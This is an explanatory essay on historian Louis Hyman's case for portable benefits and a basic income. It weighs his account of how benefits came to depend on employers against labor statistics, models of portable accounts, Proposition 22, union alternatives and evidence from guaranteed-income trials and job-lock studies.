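# Louis Hyman's proposals for benefits and a safety net that do not depend on an employer

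## Why American benefits depend on the employer, in Hyman's account

Louis Hyman is an American historian of work and business who argues that health insurance, retirement saving and other protections should belong to people rather than to their jobs. He is the Dorothy Ross Professor of Political Economy in History at Johns Hopkins University. In 2018, when he made most of his policy proposals, he directed the Institute for Workplace Studies at Cornell. He once worked for the management consultancy McKinsey, which his best-known book, *Temp* (2018), discusses at length and rather unfavorably.

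*Contingent work* is work without an expectation of lasting employment, including temping, contracting, freelancing and gig work through apps such as Uber. Many contingent workers are *independent contractors*, whom US law treats as self-employed and who therefore lack most of an employee's protections and benefits. One remedy is *reclassification*, changing a worker's legal status from contractor to employee so that existing protections apply. Another is to provide *portable benefits*, meaning health cover, retirement saving or paid leave that belong to the worker and continue when the job or client changes. Governments can also run *social insurance*, public schemes that are usually funded by contributions and pay out for covered risks such as unemployment, illness or old age.

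Hyman wants benefits separated from the workplace because he thinks they became tied to it through the particular economy and fights of the 1930s and 1940s.

### How security came to sit with the employer

Hyman said in a WFAE radio interview, *The Origin Story Of The Gig Economy*, that for about a hundred years industrial work did not give most Americans a good life. Workers changed that by organising. A new union federation, the Congress of Industrial Organizations, broke away from the older craft unions to recruit factory workers, and the United Auto Workers forced General Motors, then the largest corporation in the world, to sign a contract. The lawmakers of the New Deal, Franklin Roosevelt's reform programme, wrote security into law, but they tied it to the kind of full-time jobs that car and aircraft makers offered.

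Health insurance and pensions came largely through bargaining. *Ad Hoc Nation*, a review of *Temp* in The Nation, explains that a new car factory took years to pay for itself, and a strike in the meantime could ruin the investment. Even expensive labour cost less than idle machines. After a huge wave of strikes in 1945, General Motors and the United Auto Workers agreed in 1950 on a five-year contract that became known as the Treaty of Detroit. Workers got cost-of-living raises, health insurance, retirement funds and a grievance process, while the company got a period of calm and predictable labour costs. Other large companies made similar deals in the following years, and that package became the standard for a good job.

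In Hyman's account, employers paid for benefits to avoid labor unrest. A firm with no costly plant to keep running and no union had much less reason to pay for them. Electronics firms were in this position. Their products changed too quickly for them to automate most of the assembly, so they relied on very poorly paid immigrants hired through subcontractors. Hyman describes women screwing parts onto circuit boards with their fingernails.

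Those women were among the many workers the postwar settlement left out, who also included African Americans, undocumented migrants and most other women who worked for wages. Hyman calls these workers' experience a rehearsal for everyone else's jobs today. *Just How Precarious Is the US Economy?* (Jacobin, 2019) agrees that New Deal labour law largely passed over farm and domestic workers, but finds the account incomplete because New Deal-era unions also gave excluded groups a framework for organising, which later helped them towards fuller rights. Hyman also thinks that the men the settlement did cover traded autonomy for security, and that assembly-line work was soul-breaking at any wage.

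### Who undid it, and whether technology made them

Elmer Winter, a Milwaukee lawyer, founded the temp agency Manpower in 1948 after he could not find anyone to type a Supreme Court brief at short notice. Temps did not qualify for benefits or expect raises, and Winter reassured permanent staff by presenting his temps as wives earning a little extra while a secretary took her holiday. By the end of the 1950s, he wanted companies to replace their entire workforces with temps. Nearly all the Fortune 500 companies already used his agency, and he could show them that the change would be cheaper, but few accepted.

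Companies came round to using outside labor in the 1970s. A bubble in conglomerates, companies spanning unrelated industries, had burst in 1969, and a recession followed. Executives hired management consultants, who told them to keep a small core of adaptable staff and buy in the rest. Hyman emphasizes the consultants' own careers. At McKinsey, anyone who missed promotion within a few years had to leave, and in the 1960s only 17 percent of the consultants who joined from business school made partner. Most of those who left could expect a lucrative job elsewhere. The consultants saw little wrong with insecurity, and they advised companies to rely on people who lived with it too. By 1988, 90 percent of American businesses employed temps.

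In *It's Not Technology That's Disrupting Our Jobs* (New York Times, August 2018), Hyman argued that changes in how people organise work usually come first and technology then speeds them up. His model is what historians call the "industrious revolution" of the eighteenth century. Before it, independent farming households spun and wove cloth at home. Then manufacturers gathered workers under one roof, divided up their tasks, supervised them and paid them a wage. A power loom made sense only after that, since scattered home weavers would have had no use for one. Hyman thinks the past four decades have been a second industrious revolution. Uber is "a symptom, not a cause," he wrote, because businesses had already loosened their ties to workers before companies like Uber took advantage of an insecure workforce.

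Winter's story is the best evidence for this. In 1950 a manager could hire a temp with a phone call, almost as easily as with an app today, and the savings were obvious. Companies still refused for about twenty years. On Hyman's account, they changed course because the idea of what a corporation was for had changed, and managers came to put share prices and short-term gains ahead of production and long-term investment. Executives facing recession and a collapsed conglomerate were not choosing freely, though, and competitors that cut their payrolls would have put pressure on companies that did not.

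Hyman's claim that boards and legislators made work insecure matters for policy because others can decide differently, whereas governments could do little except limit the harm if machines were the cause. He ended the essay by naming portable benefits, a universal basic income (a regular cash payment to everyone) and reclassification as possible routes, without choosing among them. The Nation's reviewer asked why people shouldn't fight to get the steady job back, since people both made and unmade it. Hyman's answer is that the old arrangement depended on the growth and industries of one unusual period and cannot be restored. He does want workers to organise, and has mentioned digital hiring halls and platform cooperatives, which are online marketplaces that their workers own and govern. The reviewer thinks he gives up on established unions too easily. That complaint seems fair, because showing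 that insecurity was a choice does not show which alternative is achievable.

### The 94 percent figure

In the same essay, Hyman wrote that 94 percent of net new jobs over the previous ten years were outside traditional employment. If that were right, American benefits would depend on a kind of job whose numbers had almost stopped growing.

The number comes from the economists Lawrence Katz of Harvard and Alan Krueger of Princeton. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics had not run its survey of such work since 2005, so in late 2015 they put a version of its questions to an online panel, and 3,850 people completed it. In *The Rise and Nature of Alternative Work Arrangements in the United States*, Katz and Krueger (2016) counted four groups by main job: independent contractors and freelancers, on-call workers, temp agency workers, and people whose employer contracts out their services. Together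 these made up 15.8 percent of workers, up from 10.7 percent in 2005.

Total employment grew by 9.1 million over the decade. The two percentages imply that alternative work grew by 8.6 million, or about 94 percent of that total. This is a ratio of net changes, so it does not mean that 94 of every 100 people who found a job became temps or freelancers, although The Nation's reviewer put it nearly that way. The ratio is also very sensitive to survey error. One percentage point of the 2015 workforce is about 1.5 million people, a sixth of the decade's job growth, and a survey of a few thousand people can easily be off by a point or two.

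The figure was off by more than that. When the Bureau repeated its own survey in May 2017, the share was 10.1 percent, slightly lower than in 2005. The Bureau published this in June 2018, two months before Hyman's essay appeared with the older figure. In *Understanding Trends in Alternative Work Arrangements in the United States*, Katz and Krueger (2019) reexamined their earlier work and cut the estimated rise from five percentage points to one or two. Their panel had far too many people with several jobs (13.1 percent, against 5.2 percent in the government's monthly survey), which explained 2.1 points of the gap between their result and the Bureau's. Another 1.5 points may reflect the Bureau's practice of letting one member of a household answer for another, since people report less alternative work for relatives than for themselves. The weaker job market of 2015 accounted for 0.6 points.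 Repeating the original division with a rise of one or two points gives between 27 and 44 percent, instead of 94 percent.

Tax records show more Americans with self-employment income, but Katz and Krueger report that the growth came from people earning small amounts from it, often under $2,500 a year and on top of other earnings. The share of workers whose main income was $15,000 or more from self-employment had not noticeably risen since 2000.

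Jacobin's reviewer thought the revision undermined much of Hyman's programme. If the economy is not turning everyone into a temp, there is less reason to stop defending security that comes with a job. Giving up the argument over who counts as an employee could also help companies that should be treating their workers as employees. The reviewer slightly overstates the revision by describing it as essentially no change, since Katz and Krueger still found a modest rise. Later data are closer to the reviewer's version than to Hyman's. The percentages below, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contingent jobs and alternative work arrangements* (2024), refer to people's main jobs.

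| Share of all workers | 1995 | 2005 | 2017 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent contractors | 6.7 | 7.4 | 6.9 | 7.4 |
| On-call workers | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Temp agency workers | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Workers from contract firms | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

In July 2023 there were 11.9 million contractors and 945,000 agency temps, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 89.9 percent of workers in traditional arrangements. The Bureau uses the word "contingent" more narrowly, for jobs that people do not expect to last, and 4.3 percent of workers had one, down from 4.9 percent in 1995. Temping may have picked up since. Yosif (2026), in *American Staffing Association chief economist*, points out that temporary help had added the second-highest number of jobs of more than 300 industries so far that year. But Yosif works for the industry's trade body, and agency temps started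 from a base of only 0.6 percent of workers, so even after a good year they would still be a small share.

App work is a small part of all this. Roughly one percent of workers arrange work through an online platform in a given month, according to the Gig Economy Data Hub's *How many gig workers are there?*

Hyman led a contentious Cornell study of one such group, Seattle's Uber and Lyft drivers. It used data from both companies and found that the typical driver made over $23 an hour after expenses in one week of autumn 2019. The New York Times' *When Scholars Collaborate With Tech Companies, How Reliable Are the Findings?* (2020) reported that the companies had approached him and paid Cornell $120,000 towards costs, though the professors took no money. James Parrott and Michael Reich, economists working for the city with cruder data and a survey of drivers, estimated $9.73, a figure that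 also appears in NELP's *App-Based Workers Speak* (2021). Hyman's team left out some waiting time and most of the cost of owning a car, and he conceded that these assumptions might have raised the result somewhat.

### What is left of the argument

The flat figures in the table weaken Hyman's forecast more than his history. The Bureau's series begins in 1995, and nine in ten businesses were already using temps seven years earlier. If companies did most of their reorganising between 1970 and 1990, one would expect level figures afterwards, but one would also expect them if little had changed, so the survey cannot settle the question. It does support him on technology, since about a tenth of workers were already outside standard employment in 1995, long before ride-hailing apps. It does not support his claim near the end of *Temp* that "all the new jobs are in the flexible economy."

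Hyman also argues that "you don't need to replace everybody to make the rest insecure," meaning that permanent staff who know a temp could take their place will ask for less. This is plausible, but counting temps can't confirm or refute it. Testing it would require comparing pay and job tenure among permanent workers in firms that use many temps and firms that use few. The official count also misses some outsourcing. The Bureau includes contract-firm workers only if they usually serve one client, at that client's premises, so a cleaner whose employer sends her to a dozen offices counts as a traditional employee.

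The case for changing how people get benefits is stronger, because it does not depend on growth in the share of workers outside traditional jobs. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contingent and Alternative Employment Arrangements Summary* (2024), 54.4 percent of workers in traditional arrangements had health insurance through their employer in 2023, against 16.6 percent of agency temps. Counting cover from any source, including a relative's policy or a government programme, 84.9 percent of traditional workers were insured, compared with 74.2 percent of independent contractors and 60.8 percent of temps. Jacobin's reviewer would rather close such gaps by making companies treat more of these people as employees. Some of them would surely welcome that. But 80.3 percent of independent contractors told the Bureau that they preferred their arrangement, and only 8.3 percent wanted a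 traditional one, so a benefit that required becoming an employee would make most of them give up an arrangement they prefer.

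## Separating health insurance and retirement saving from the job

Hyman put the proposal most plainly in WhoWhatWhy's *Temp Work* (2018), a podcast interview from August of that year, the week *Temp* came out. He said that Americans could regain their independence at work if the country could "de-couple the benefits, the health care, the retirement, from an employer" and provide them to independent workers some other way. Talented people, he said, were "tied to desks by chains of benefits." He added that *Temp* lays out a conservative and a liberal way to do this, because he wanted the left and the right to accept that work was heading in this direction.

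Hyman did not tell the interviewer what the two ways were, and the book's reviewers don't explain them either. Truthdig's *The Permanent Temp Economy* confirms that he offers ideas for both camps but doesn't describe them, and its reviewer finds the ones that look back to Franklin Roosevelt the most promising. Publishers Weekly's *Temp* (2018) mentions stronger incentives for owning a small business. A review reproduced in My Inner Voice's *Temp. How to fire core workers and make them unhappy TEMPs* (2018) names health insurance and a basic income as the support he thinks workers need, and one reader on Goodreads remembers a discussion of "universal, portable benefits." None of these sources describes a scheme with a contribution rate and someone to run it. In his New York Times essay, portable benefits were one of three ideas he credited to "pundits," and other people worked out the designs.

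### How a portable account works

*Splitting jobs from benefits has a long way to go* (Bloomberg View, 2015) quotes a speech by David Rolf, then president of a Seattle local of the Service Employees International Union. Rolf imagined employers responsible for fair pay, humane scheduling, non-discrimination and safety, "and nothing else." Everything beyond that would come from a "portable, universal, prorated" social contract owned by workers. With the venture capitalist Nick Hanauer, he developed this into a plan called the Shared Security System. Every employer would pay into an account in the worker's name, in proportion to the hours worked, and the account would pay for health insurance, retirement saving and paid leave.

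In *Portable Benefits and Multi-Employer Contribution*, Adusumilli describes the same mechanism for a worker with several clients. Each client pays in according to the work done, the worker owns and controls the account, and coverage continues when a job for one client ends. A public agency, a private benefits company or a union-run fund could hold the money.

If someone works 20 hours a week for one payer and 10 hours each for two others, and each payer must contribute $2 an hour to the worker's account, the first pays $40 a week and the others $20 each, for a total of $4,160 over a full year. The average premium for single cover through an employer was $9,325 in 2025, according to KFF, a health research organisation. The account would therefore pay for about 45 percent of such a policy and leave nothing for retirement. Covering the whole premium would take roughly $4.48 an hour, and a family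 policy, at just under $27,000, would take about $13 an hour.

Paid holiday and retirement saving are easier to divide by hours worked than health insurance is. A person who works half the hours can earn half the holiday, and a small retirement contribution is still worth having, but a worker who has only 45 percent of a premium can't buy part of a policy. The rest has to come from the worker or from government subsidies for people who buy their own insurance. The account also receives nothing in a week without work, while the premium stays the same.

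Still, $4,160 is much more than the law now guarantees this person. The Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health reform, penalises larger companies that don't offer insurance to their full-time staff, and it counts people as full-time from 30 hours a week. Somebody with three part-time jobs can work 40 hours a week and have no claim to insurance from any of the employers. Reclassifying the person as an employee in all three jobs wouldn't solve this problem.

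Retirement saving is the easier half of Hyman's proposal because much of it is already separate from the employer. Dorf on Law's *Job-Linked Benefits Revisited* (2019) describes the near-complete move from defined-benefit pensions, in which a company keeps paying its former workers, to defined-contribution plans, in which each worker builds up savings. Defined-contribution plans suit people who change jobs often, but they leave workers with the risk that their investments will do badly. Independent workers can open their own retirement accounts, though without a company's contributions.

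Moving health insurance to individual accounts could break up the large pools that employer plans create. According to an essay from the USC Schaeffer Center, a health policy institute, these pools cover millions of people, including young and healthy workers who might not buy insurance for themselves. Their premiums help pay for the care of colleagues who fall ill. If people used individual accounts to shop alone, they would need another pool to join, such as a public insurance exchange or a fund covering a whole industry.

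Tax-funded universal cover avoids most of these difficulties. Everyone belongs to one pool, so nobody has to record hours, divide a premium among clients or work out what happens in a month without work. It would also make it easier to leave a job than an account could, since cover would not depend on working at all. But taxes would have to replace what employers now spend, and most insured workers would have to give up their current plan. An account can be added to the present system without either change, which is probably why legislators have spent more time on accounts.

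### Existing schemes and the question of contractor status

Since 1999, New York has had a benefit for one industry that does not depend on an employer. State law created the Black Car Fund, which insures drivers of hired cars against injury at work even though they are independent contractors. Passengers pay for it through a small surcharge on each fare. Drivers do not need individual accounts, and those who take bookings from two companies have the same protection as those who work for one. The fund's main weakness is its narrow coverage, since it began as injury insurance and does not replace a health plan.

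California's Proposition 22 is a poorer model. *From Faceless to In-Your-Face Bosses* (Dabscheck, 2020) reports that Uber, Lyft and similar companies spent over $205 million on this 2020 ballot measure. The measure declared app-based drivers independent contractors and overturned a state law that would have made the companies employ them. In return, drivers got a minimum rate for time spent on trips and some help with health premiums. The California Supreme Court upheld the measure in 2024.

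Each company's health payment depends on how many hours a week a driver averages on its trips, not counting time spent waiting for passengers. Drivers who average at least 25 hours get the full amount, those who average between 15 and 25 get half, and those below 15 get nothing. Someone who drives 20 hours a week for one app and less than 15 for each of two others would get half a stipend from the first and nothing from the other two. Dabscheck cites a finding that 53 percent of Uber drivers drive 15 hours a week or less, so a rule like this excludes a large share of them. Even a payment of $2 for every hour driven would give someone driving 15 hours a week only $1,560 a year.

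Several states have since tried a voluntary approach. Utah passed a law in 2023 that lets companies contribute to contractors' benefits without those payments counting as evidence that the contractors are employees. Alabama and Tennessee passed laws on portable benefits in 2025. In a pilot that began in Pennsylvania in 2024, the delivery company DoorDash paid eligible couriers an extra 4 percent of their pre-tip earnings to spend on benefits. In July 2025 Senator Bill Cassidy of Louisiana introduced a federal bill that would protect companies in much the same way as Utah's law. Adusumilli concludes that no portable account yet exists at scale in a "legally settled, operationally proven form."

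Supporters see the voluntary laws as removing a legal risk. Today, if a company gives contractors health insurance, a court might treat it as their employer, so the cautious choice is to give them nothing. *Portable Benefits* (2024), a briefing from the advocacy group Independent Women's Voice, argues that workers should be able to get benefits "without sacrificing" their contractor status. That will appeal to the large majority of contractors who told the Bureau of Labor Statistics that they prefer their arrangement.

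Duff, in *No Grand Bargain*, calls the idea "statutory evasion and obfuscation." He objects to trading well-defined legal cover for whatever a company chooses to offer. A company might like that trade. Dabscheck reports an estimate that firms cut their costs by about 30 percent when they avoid employing people, so contributing 4 percent of earnings would be a cheap way to protect that saving. Employee status also brings a minimum wage, unemployment benefits, protection from discrimination and the right to unionise, most of which a benefits account can't supply.

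Duff's objection is persuasive against voluntary schemes and against Proposition 22, under which companies provided modest benefits in exchange for keeping their workers classified as contractors. It has much less force against Rolf's version, because if every payer had to contribute at the same rate for employees and contractors, a company would save nothing on those benefits by calling its workers contractors. The difference between voluntary schemes and Rolf's version was easy to miss in 2015, when technology executives and union leaders signed a joint letter calling for benefits that workers could take with them. In the letter, which OnLabor quotes, they asked that everyone have "access to the option" of an affordable safety net, which could mean an account that nobody pays into.

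Reclassifying contractors as employees remains the better answer for people whose supposed client behaves like a boss. Dabscheck describes how Uber could change drivers' pay at will and remove them from the app for refusing too many jobs. Reclassification is a poor fit for a designer who sets her own prices for three clients. Hyman also doubts it because companies can afford to lose the lawsuits. The Nation recounts his example of Microsoft, where programmers sued because they did employees' work but were classed as contractors. They won a settlement of $97 million, less than half a percent of a year's revenue, which Hyman judged a "bargain" for Microsoft.

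### Who would win the benefits and who would run them

Hyman expects workers to win new protections by organising, and he does not insist that they do so legally. He told WhoWhatWhy that labour could learn from Uber, which ignored local rules until it was strong enough to change them. General Motors workers had done much the same in the 1930s. Their sit-down strike was "clearly illegal" because they had seized the company's property, "and yet they made it legal by their power," which he defines as "who gets to write the rules."

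Hyman has mentioned two kinds of organisation that might build up such power now, one of which is the digital hiring hall. A hiring hall is an office, traditionally run by a union, that sends workers to employers for short-term jobs, and a digital one would do this online. On WFAE he mentioned it only as something others were trying.

He says much more about platform cooperatives, in passages from *Temp* quoted in Legalienate's *How The "Information Superhighway" Led Us to Digital Socialism* (2018). Uber, Upwork and Etsy take a cut of each sale, as Manpower did before them, and a platform owned by its workers could return that money to them. "Imagine a temp agency owned by the temps," he writes. Cooperatives have usually struggled to raise capital, but he points out that open-source software now makes a platform cheap to set up. He admits that running a cooperative is hard when nobody is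 in charge, and hopes technology might solve that problem too.

These passages are about income and control, but don't explain how a cooperative would provide health insurance. It could put part of the returned fees into a shared fund, but a few expensive illnesses could ruin a small cooperative's fund. Cheap software also doesn't bring in customers. A new ride-hailing cooperative needs enough drivers to attract passengers and enough passengers to keep the drivers, and the established companies spent investors' money for years to get both.

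The Nation's reviewer complains that Hyman never describes the new institutions in detail and urges workers to seek political change without saying what they should ask for. The reviewer is also surprised that he expects so little of existing unions. Unions can't represent contractors under current law, but they still had many permanent employees to organise, since just under 7 percent of private-sector workers were members. They could also help wrongly classified contractors win employee status, and union-backed campaigns such as the Fight for $15 had already reached workers outside traditional workplaces.

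Hyman has some reason to expect that a new workforce will need new organisations, because factory workers in the 1930s organised through a new federation. His account of the sit-down strike also implies that workers gain power first and the legal details follow. But the strikers could occupy a factory full of expensive machinery and stop it earning money, whereas Uber's drivers own the cars, and when some of them stop work, others can take the trips. The ethnographer Alex Rosenblat, whose research Dabscheck reviews, found that occasional drivers function "a bit like scabs" because they accept conditions that full-timers can't live on.

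The reviewer is more persuasive than Hyman on unions. American building unions have provided something close to portable benefits for decades. Each contractor pays an hourly sum into a joint fund, and members keep their health cover and pension as they move between sites. The law reserves these funds mainly for employees, and independent contractors who agree on prices among themselves can violate antitrust law. That obstacle has begun to weaken. Seattle passed an ordinance to let contractors act collectively, Massachusetts voters gave ride-hailing drivers a path to collective bargaining in 2024, and California passed a similar law in 2025. The drivers gained a union's main power without becoming employees, which is the kind of new arrangement Hyman hoped for. The SEIU, an old union, did much of the campaigning in both states.

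Independent organisations have a harder time surviving. The Freelancers Union, which Sara Horowitz founded, arranged health insurance designed for its members. In *Mutual respect*, Jakeman recounts how the Affordable Care Act pushed them into new policies with narrower cover and higher premiums. "Our mutualist strategy was invisible to the government," Horowitz said. The same law brought insurance to millions of other Americans, so it is hard to call it a mistake. But a worker-run scheme evidently needs a secure place in law as well as willing members, and The Nation's reviewer was right to want that legal position spelled out.

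### Requiring employers to provide more

Unlike Hyman, the writer Michael Lind would keep benefits tied to the employer. In a summary for American Compass of his Tablet article *Fringe With Benefits?*, he argues that true gig workers are few and that their number has been stable for decades. He would therefore extend the employer system by requiring employers to provide health insurance, paid parental leave and paid holidays, with temporary subsidies to help small businesses adjust.

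The Bureau's figures support Lind's premise, and his plan would keep the large insurance pools intact. It might also loosen some of Hyman's "chains," because someone leaving one job could count on insurance at the next. It would do little for a person who wanted to leave and work alone. If the mandate applied only to full-time staff, employers would have a reason to keep hours short, and a person with three part-time jobs would still get nothing. If each employer had to pay a share instead, the mandate would start to resemble Rolf's prorated system.

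A mandate also makes employees more expensive. Cynthia Estlund, a law professor at New York University, addressed this problem in *What Should We Do After Work?* (Yale Law Journal, 2018). Companies can avoid the costs of employing people by using contractors or machines. Reclassifying contractors as employees removes the first option but makes the second slightly more attractive. Estlund would therefore decide what workers are entitled to separately from who should pay. Some duties, such as keeping a workplace safe, have to stay with the employer. For the rest, she would look for ways to move the cost off the payroll or extend the benefit to people who aren't employees.

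Her argument favours tax-funded cover over portable accounts. A contribution of $4.48 for every hour worked still adds to the cost of employing people, even if the money goes into an account the worker owns, and a company could avoid it by replacing the worker with a machine. Funding cover through general taxation, rather than a payroll tax, would remove that incentive to automate.

How much difference this would make depends on who bears the cost of benefits now. The USC Schaeffer Center essay cites evidence that employer health plans have contributed to flat wages, which suggests workers bear part of the cost. If so, taking premiums off the payroll would eventually raise pay, and people would not become much cheaper to employ. Estlund's case is strongest for workers near the minimum wage, because an employer can't lower their pay to offset the cost of insuring them.

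## Basic income and the claim that security encourages risk-taking

In a 2018 New York Times review of *Temp*, parts of which My Inner Voice reproduces, Jennifer Szalai reports that Hyman wants independent workers to have a basic income as well as health cover. She quotes his argument that "a minimum safety net enables maximum risk taking." Szalai doesn't say how large a payment he had in mind, or whether it would be a *universal basic income* (UBI), which people get whatever their work or income.

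His own remarks from that August are less definite. In The New York Times he only listed UBI among the pundits' ideas. He told WhoWhatWhy that people would need to know how they would get health care and a retirement income before they could work with more freedom. On the left "there's talk of a basic income," he went on, "but I think that that is worth it." He may have meant that a basic income is worth having, or that independence is worth the trouble of building a safety net. The second reading better fits his next sentence, which praised self-reliance over having a boss. The Verge's *Recode Decode* (2018) has about five minutes on the subject, starting at minute 39.

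In an interview with The World two years earlier (2016), Hyman sought much the same result without mentioning a basic income. He asked how Americans could have "freedom of work" with at least a minimum of security. He suggested higher pay and putting idle capital into new industries, as the federal government had done with aerospace in the 1930s and 1940s.

Someone who leaves a salaried job to freelance might earn more, but might also be unable to pay the rent. The argument for an income floor is that a guaranteed payment would make failure less damaging, so more people should be willing to try. The payment would also help those who already live on uneven earnings. Hyman told WhoWhatWhy that a little over half of American families see their income swing by about 30 percent from month to month. For a family that usually earns $4,000 a month, a 30 percent drop would mean losing $1,200, and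 a payment of $1,000 would replace most of it.

Hyman pointed out that many people now fill that gap by driving for Uber. A basic income might therefore shrink the low end of the gig economy while helping people with better prospects go independent. Fortune (2024) published a similar case for security, with the slogan "The safety net becomes a trampoline," in a commentary on Natalie Foster's book *The Guarantee*.

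### A floor or a replacement wage

In Carnegie Council's *The Case for Universal Basic Income, with Andrew Yang* (2018), Yang, an entrepreneur who was running for president, predicted that automation would put millions of Americans out of work. He proposed a basic income of $1,000 a month, which he called a dividend for the country's owners, funded by a 10 percent value-added tax (a sales tax that businesses pay at each stage of production). Hyman, by contrast, expected displaced workers to find other work, as they had before, and wanted them to be able to do it without a boss.

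These reasons require payments of different sizes. A floor has to cover essentials when work runs out, and Yang's $12,000 a year was almost exactly the 2018 federal poverty line for a single person. A replacement for lost wages has to be much larger. Someone earning $20 an hour full-time makes about $41,600 a year, and Yang's payment would replace 29 percent of that. Yang justified the payment by pointing to the loss of jobs, but it was only large enough to serve as a floor.

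An income floor for independent workers could go to far fewer people than a universal one. Paying $12,000 to each of the 11.9 million independent contractors whom the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted in 2023 would cost about $143 billion a year. But the government would have to decide who was really independent. Employees could register a side business to qualify, and companies would have another reason to call their staff contractors, because the state would be topping up their pay. Paying everyone would avoid these problems but cost about 22 times as much.

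The two men's reasons also affect how they treat other benefits. Hyman's floor includes health insurance, so the cash has to come on top of it. Yang's campaign also backed public health cover, but it would have made people choose between the cash and some existing aid, such as food stamps. Someone who gave up $600 a month in aid to receive the $1,000 payment would gain only $400, while a well-paid programmer would gain the full amount before tax.

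### The cost, and a large medical bill

Paying $12,000 a year to each of the roughly 265 million adults in the United States would cost about $3.18 trillion, before counting new taxes or savings from any programmes the payment replaced. The federal individual income tax raised about $2.7 trillion in 2025. Yang expected his value-added tax to raise around $800 billion, about a quarter of the cost of the payments.

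Supporters object that the $3.18 trillion figure exaggerates the burden of a UBI, and they are partly right, because the net cost is well below that. A taxpayer who receives $12,000 and pays $9,000 more in tax gains only $3,000. But the government still has to raise the whole sum, and the higher tax rates would apply to income from the businesses that the payment was supposed to encourage.

People who build AI have since taken up Yang's argument. According to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has often said that some form of basic income may become necessary as AI replaces workers. The New Republic's *The Left-Wing Policy That AI Evangelists Suddenly Love* (2025) describes Mechanize, a start-up that hopes to automate all work within 30 years. One of its founders, Tamay Besiroglu, expects AI to create enough wealth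 to support the people it puts out of work. Elon Musk has promised a "universal high income," without a detailed plan to pay for it. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in the growth AI brings. A fund that paid out 4 percent of its value each year would need about $80 trillion to give every adult $12,000 a year. These proposals start from the loss of work, so they are closer to Yang's reasoning than to Hyman's.

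Even a generous basic income would be a poor substitute for health insurance. Suppose a freelance designer with no insurance needs cancer treatment that costs $150,000. She would have to save every dollar of her basic income for twelve and a half years to pay for it. If she had insurance that met the Affordable Care Act's rules, her share of the bill for covered care in the plan's network would be at most $10,600 in 2026.

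Insurance can do this because most people don't get such a bill. If one person in a hundred does, the hundred can cover it by paying in $1,500 each. A basic income gives the same amount to the sick and the healthy, so one large enough to cover her bill would have to pay everyone $150,000, or nearly $40 trillion a year in total. She could use the cash to buy insurance, but after paying the average single premium of $9,325, she would have $2,675 left for the rest of the year. Cash is better for the more ordinary problem of a month without clients, when she still has to pay the rent and a health plan doesn't help.

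### What people did with $1,000 a month

More than 150 American guaranteed-income programmes have started since 2018, according to The 19th (2024). Most give money to selected low-income people for a limited time. OpenResearch, a non-profit lab that Altman founded, organised an unusually large and long trial. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) report its results for work and business in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*.

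The trial covered 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois. Their household incomes in 2019 were at most three times the poverty line and averaged about $29,900. A lottery assigned 1,000 of them to receive an unconditional $1,000 a month from November 2020 to October 2023, while the other 2,000 got $50 a month for comparison. The researchers combined surveys with state employment records and time diaries participants kept on their phones. In the last main survey, after about 30 months of payments, 96 percent of participants responded.

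The employment rate of people who got the larger payment was 4.1 percentage points lower than the comparison group's, and they worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week. The employment difference is 2.3 points using surveys alone and 6.6 using state records alone, but state records miss some contract and gig work. That missing work would matter a great deal for Hyman's argument if recipients had left payrolls to work for themselves. Vivalt and colleagues looked for such a shift and found no evidence of it. Income from self-employment and gigs barely changed, and recipients used most of their extra time for leisure.

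The researchers asked people how willing they were to take financial risks and had them choose between gambles with real money at stake. Recipients were more willing to take risks than the comparison group. They were also more interested in starting a business, based on questions such as whether they had an idea for one and how likely they were to start one within five years. But the effect on actually starting one was close to zero and not statistically significant.

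The cash made people more open to risk, which supports the first half of Hyman's claim, but few acted on it during the trial, which counts against the second. One possible reason is that starting a business takes money up front, and participants spent nearly all of each payment as it came. The cash also gave them more time to look for work, and periods without work lasted about 0.8 months longer, on top of an average of 7.8. But they didn't find better jobs, and the researchers could rule out even small improvements in job quality.

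Supporters of UBI can fairly reply that three years isn't long enough. A business may take that long to make a profit, and everyone in the trial knew when the money would stop. The increase was in people's intentions for the next five years, so some may still act on them. A national scheme would also give money to a new firm's customers, which a trial spread over 19 counties couldn't reproduce. OpenResearch did report more business activity among Black recipients and women in the third year, although a result in a few subgroups is more likely to occur by chance than one across the whole sample.

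A permanent payment could also reduce work further, since a payment for life is worth far more than one for three years. Nobody in the trial paid higher taxes to fund the payments. In a national scheme, people whose businesses succeeded would pay more tax, which would reduce the reward for taking the risk.

The closest thing to a permanent, universal payment in the United States is the dividend that Alaska has paid its residents from oil wealth since 1982. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that it did not lower overall employment but did increase part-time work. The employment result is reassuring, but the dividend was only $1,606 in 2019, about an eighth of what Yang proposed, and Alaska doesn't need an income tax to fund it.

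Ireland has come closer to testing an income floor for people who already work independently. From 2022 it paid €325 a week to 2,000 artists chosen by lottery, and they spent several more hours a week on their art than a comparison group did. The artists had chosen their insecure careers before the payments began, so the scheme can show that cash helps people stay independent, but not that it persuades them to leave a steady job. Helping people stay independent is still a large part of what Hyman wants, and the evidence that a basic income does this is better.

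The American trial also left out most of the desk workers whom Hyman sees as held by "chains of benefits," many of them because their incomes were above its limit. Of those who did take part, 42 percent had no job at the start. The research on health insurance is more relevant to people with good benefits to lose.

### Does health insurance keep people in their jobs?

Economists use the term *job lock* for staying in a job mainly to keep its benefits, above all health insurance. In a 1994 study, Brigitte Madrian compared men who would lose their cover if they changed jobs with men who had other cover, such as a wife's policy. She estimated that job lock cut the share who left voluntarily each year by a quarter, from 16 to 12 percent. But many people who change jobs go to another employer rather than start a business. In a 1996 study of moves into self-employment, Douglas Holtz-Eakin, John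 Penrod and Harvey Rosen found no clear effect of insurance.

Robert Fairlie, Kanika Kapur and Susan Gates found a better test in 2011. Americans become eligible for Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, at 65. Little else about workers changes in the month they turn 65, so a sudden jump in business ownership at that age is probably due to Medicare. They found that the share of male workers who owned a business rose from about 25 to 28 percent, with no similar jump at other ages. This is good evidence that some people wait for insurance before they work for themselves. But people of 65 often have savings, a pension and decades of contacts, so a 30-year-old with a mortgage might respond differently.

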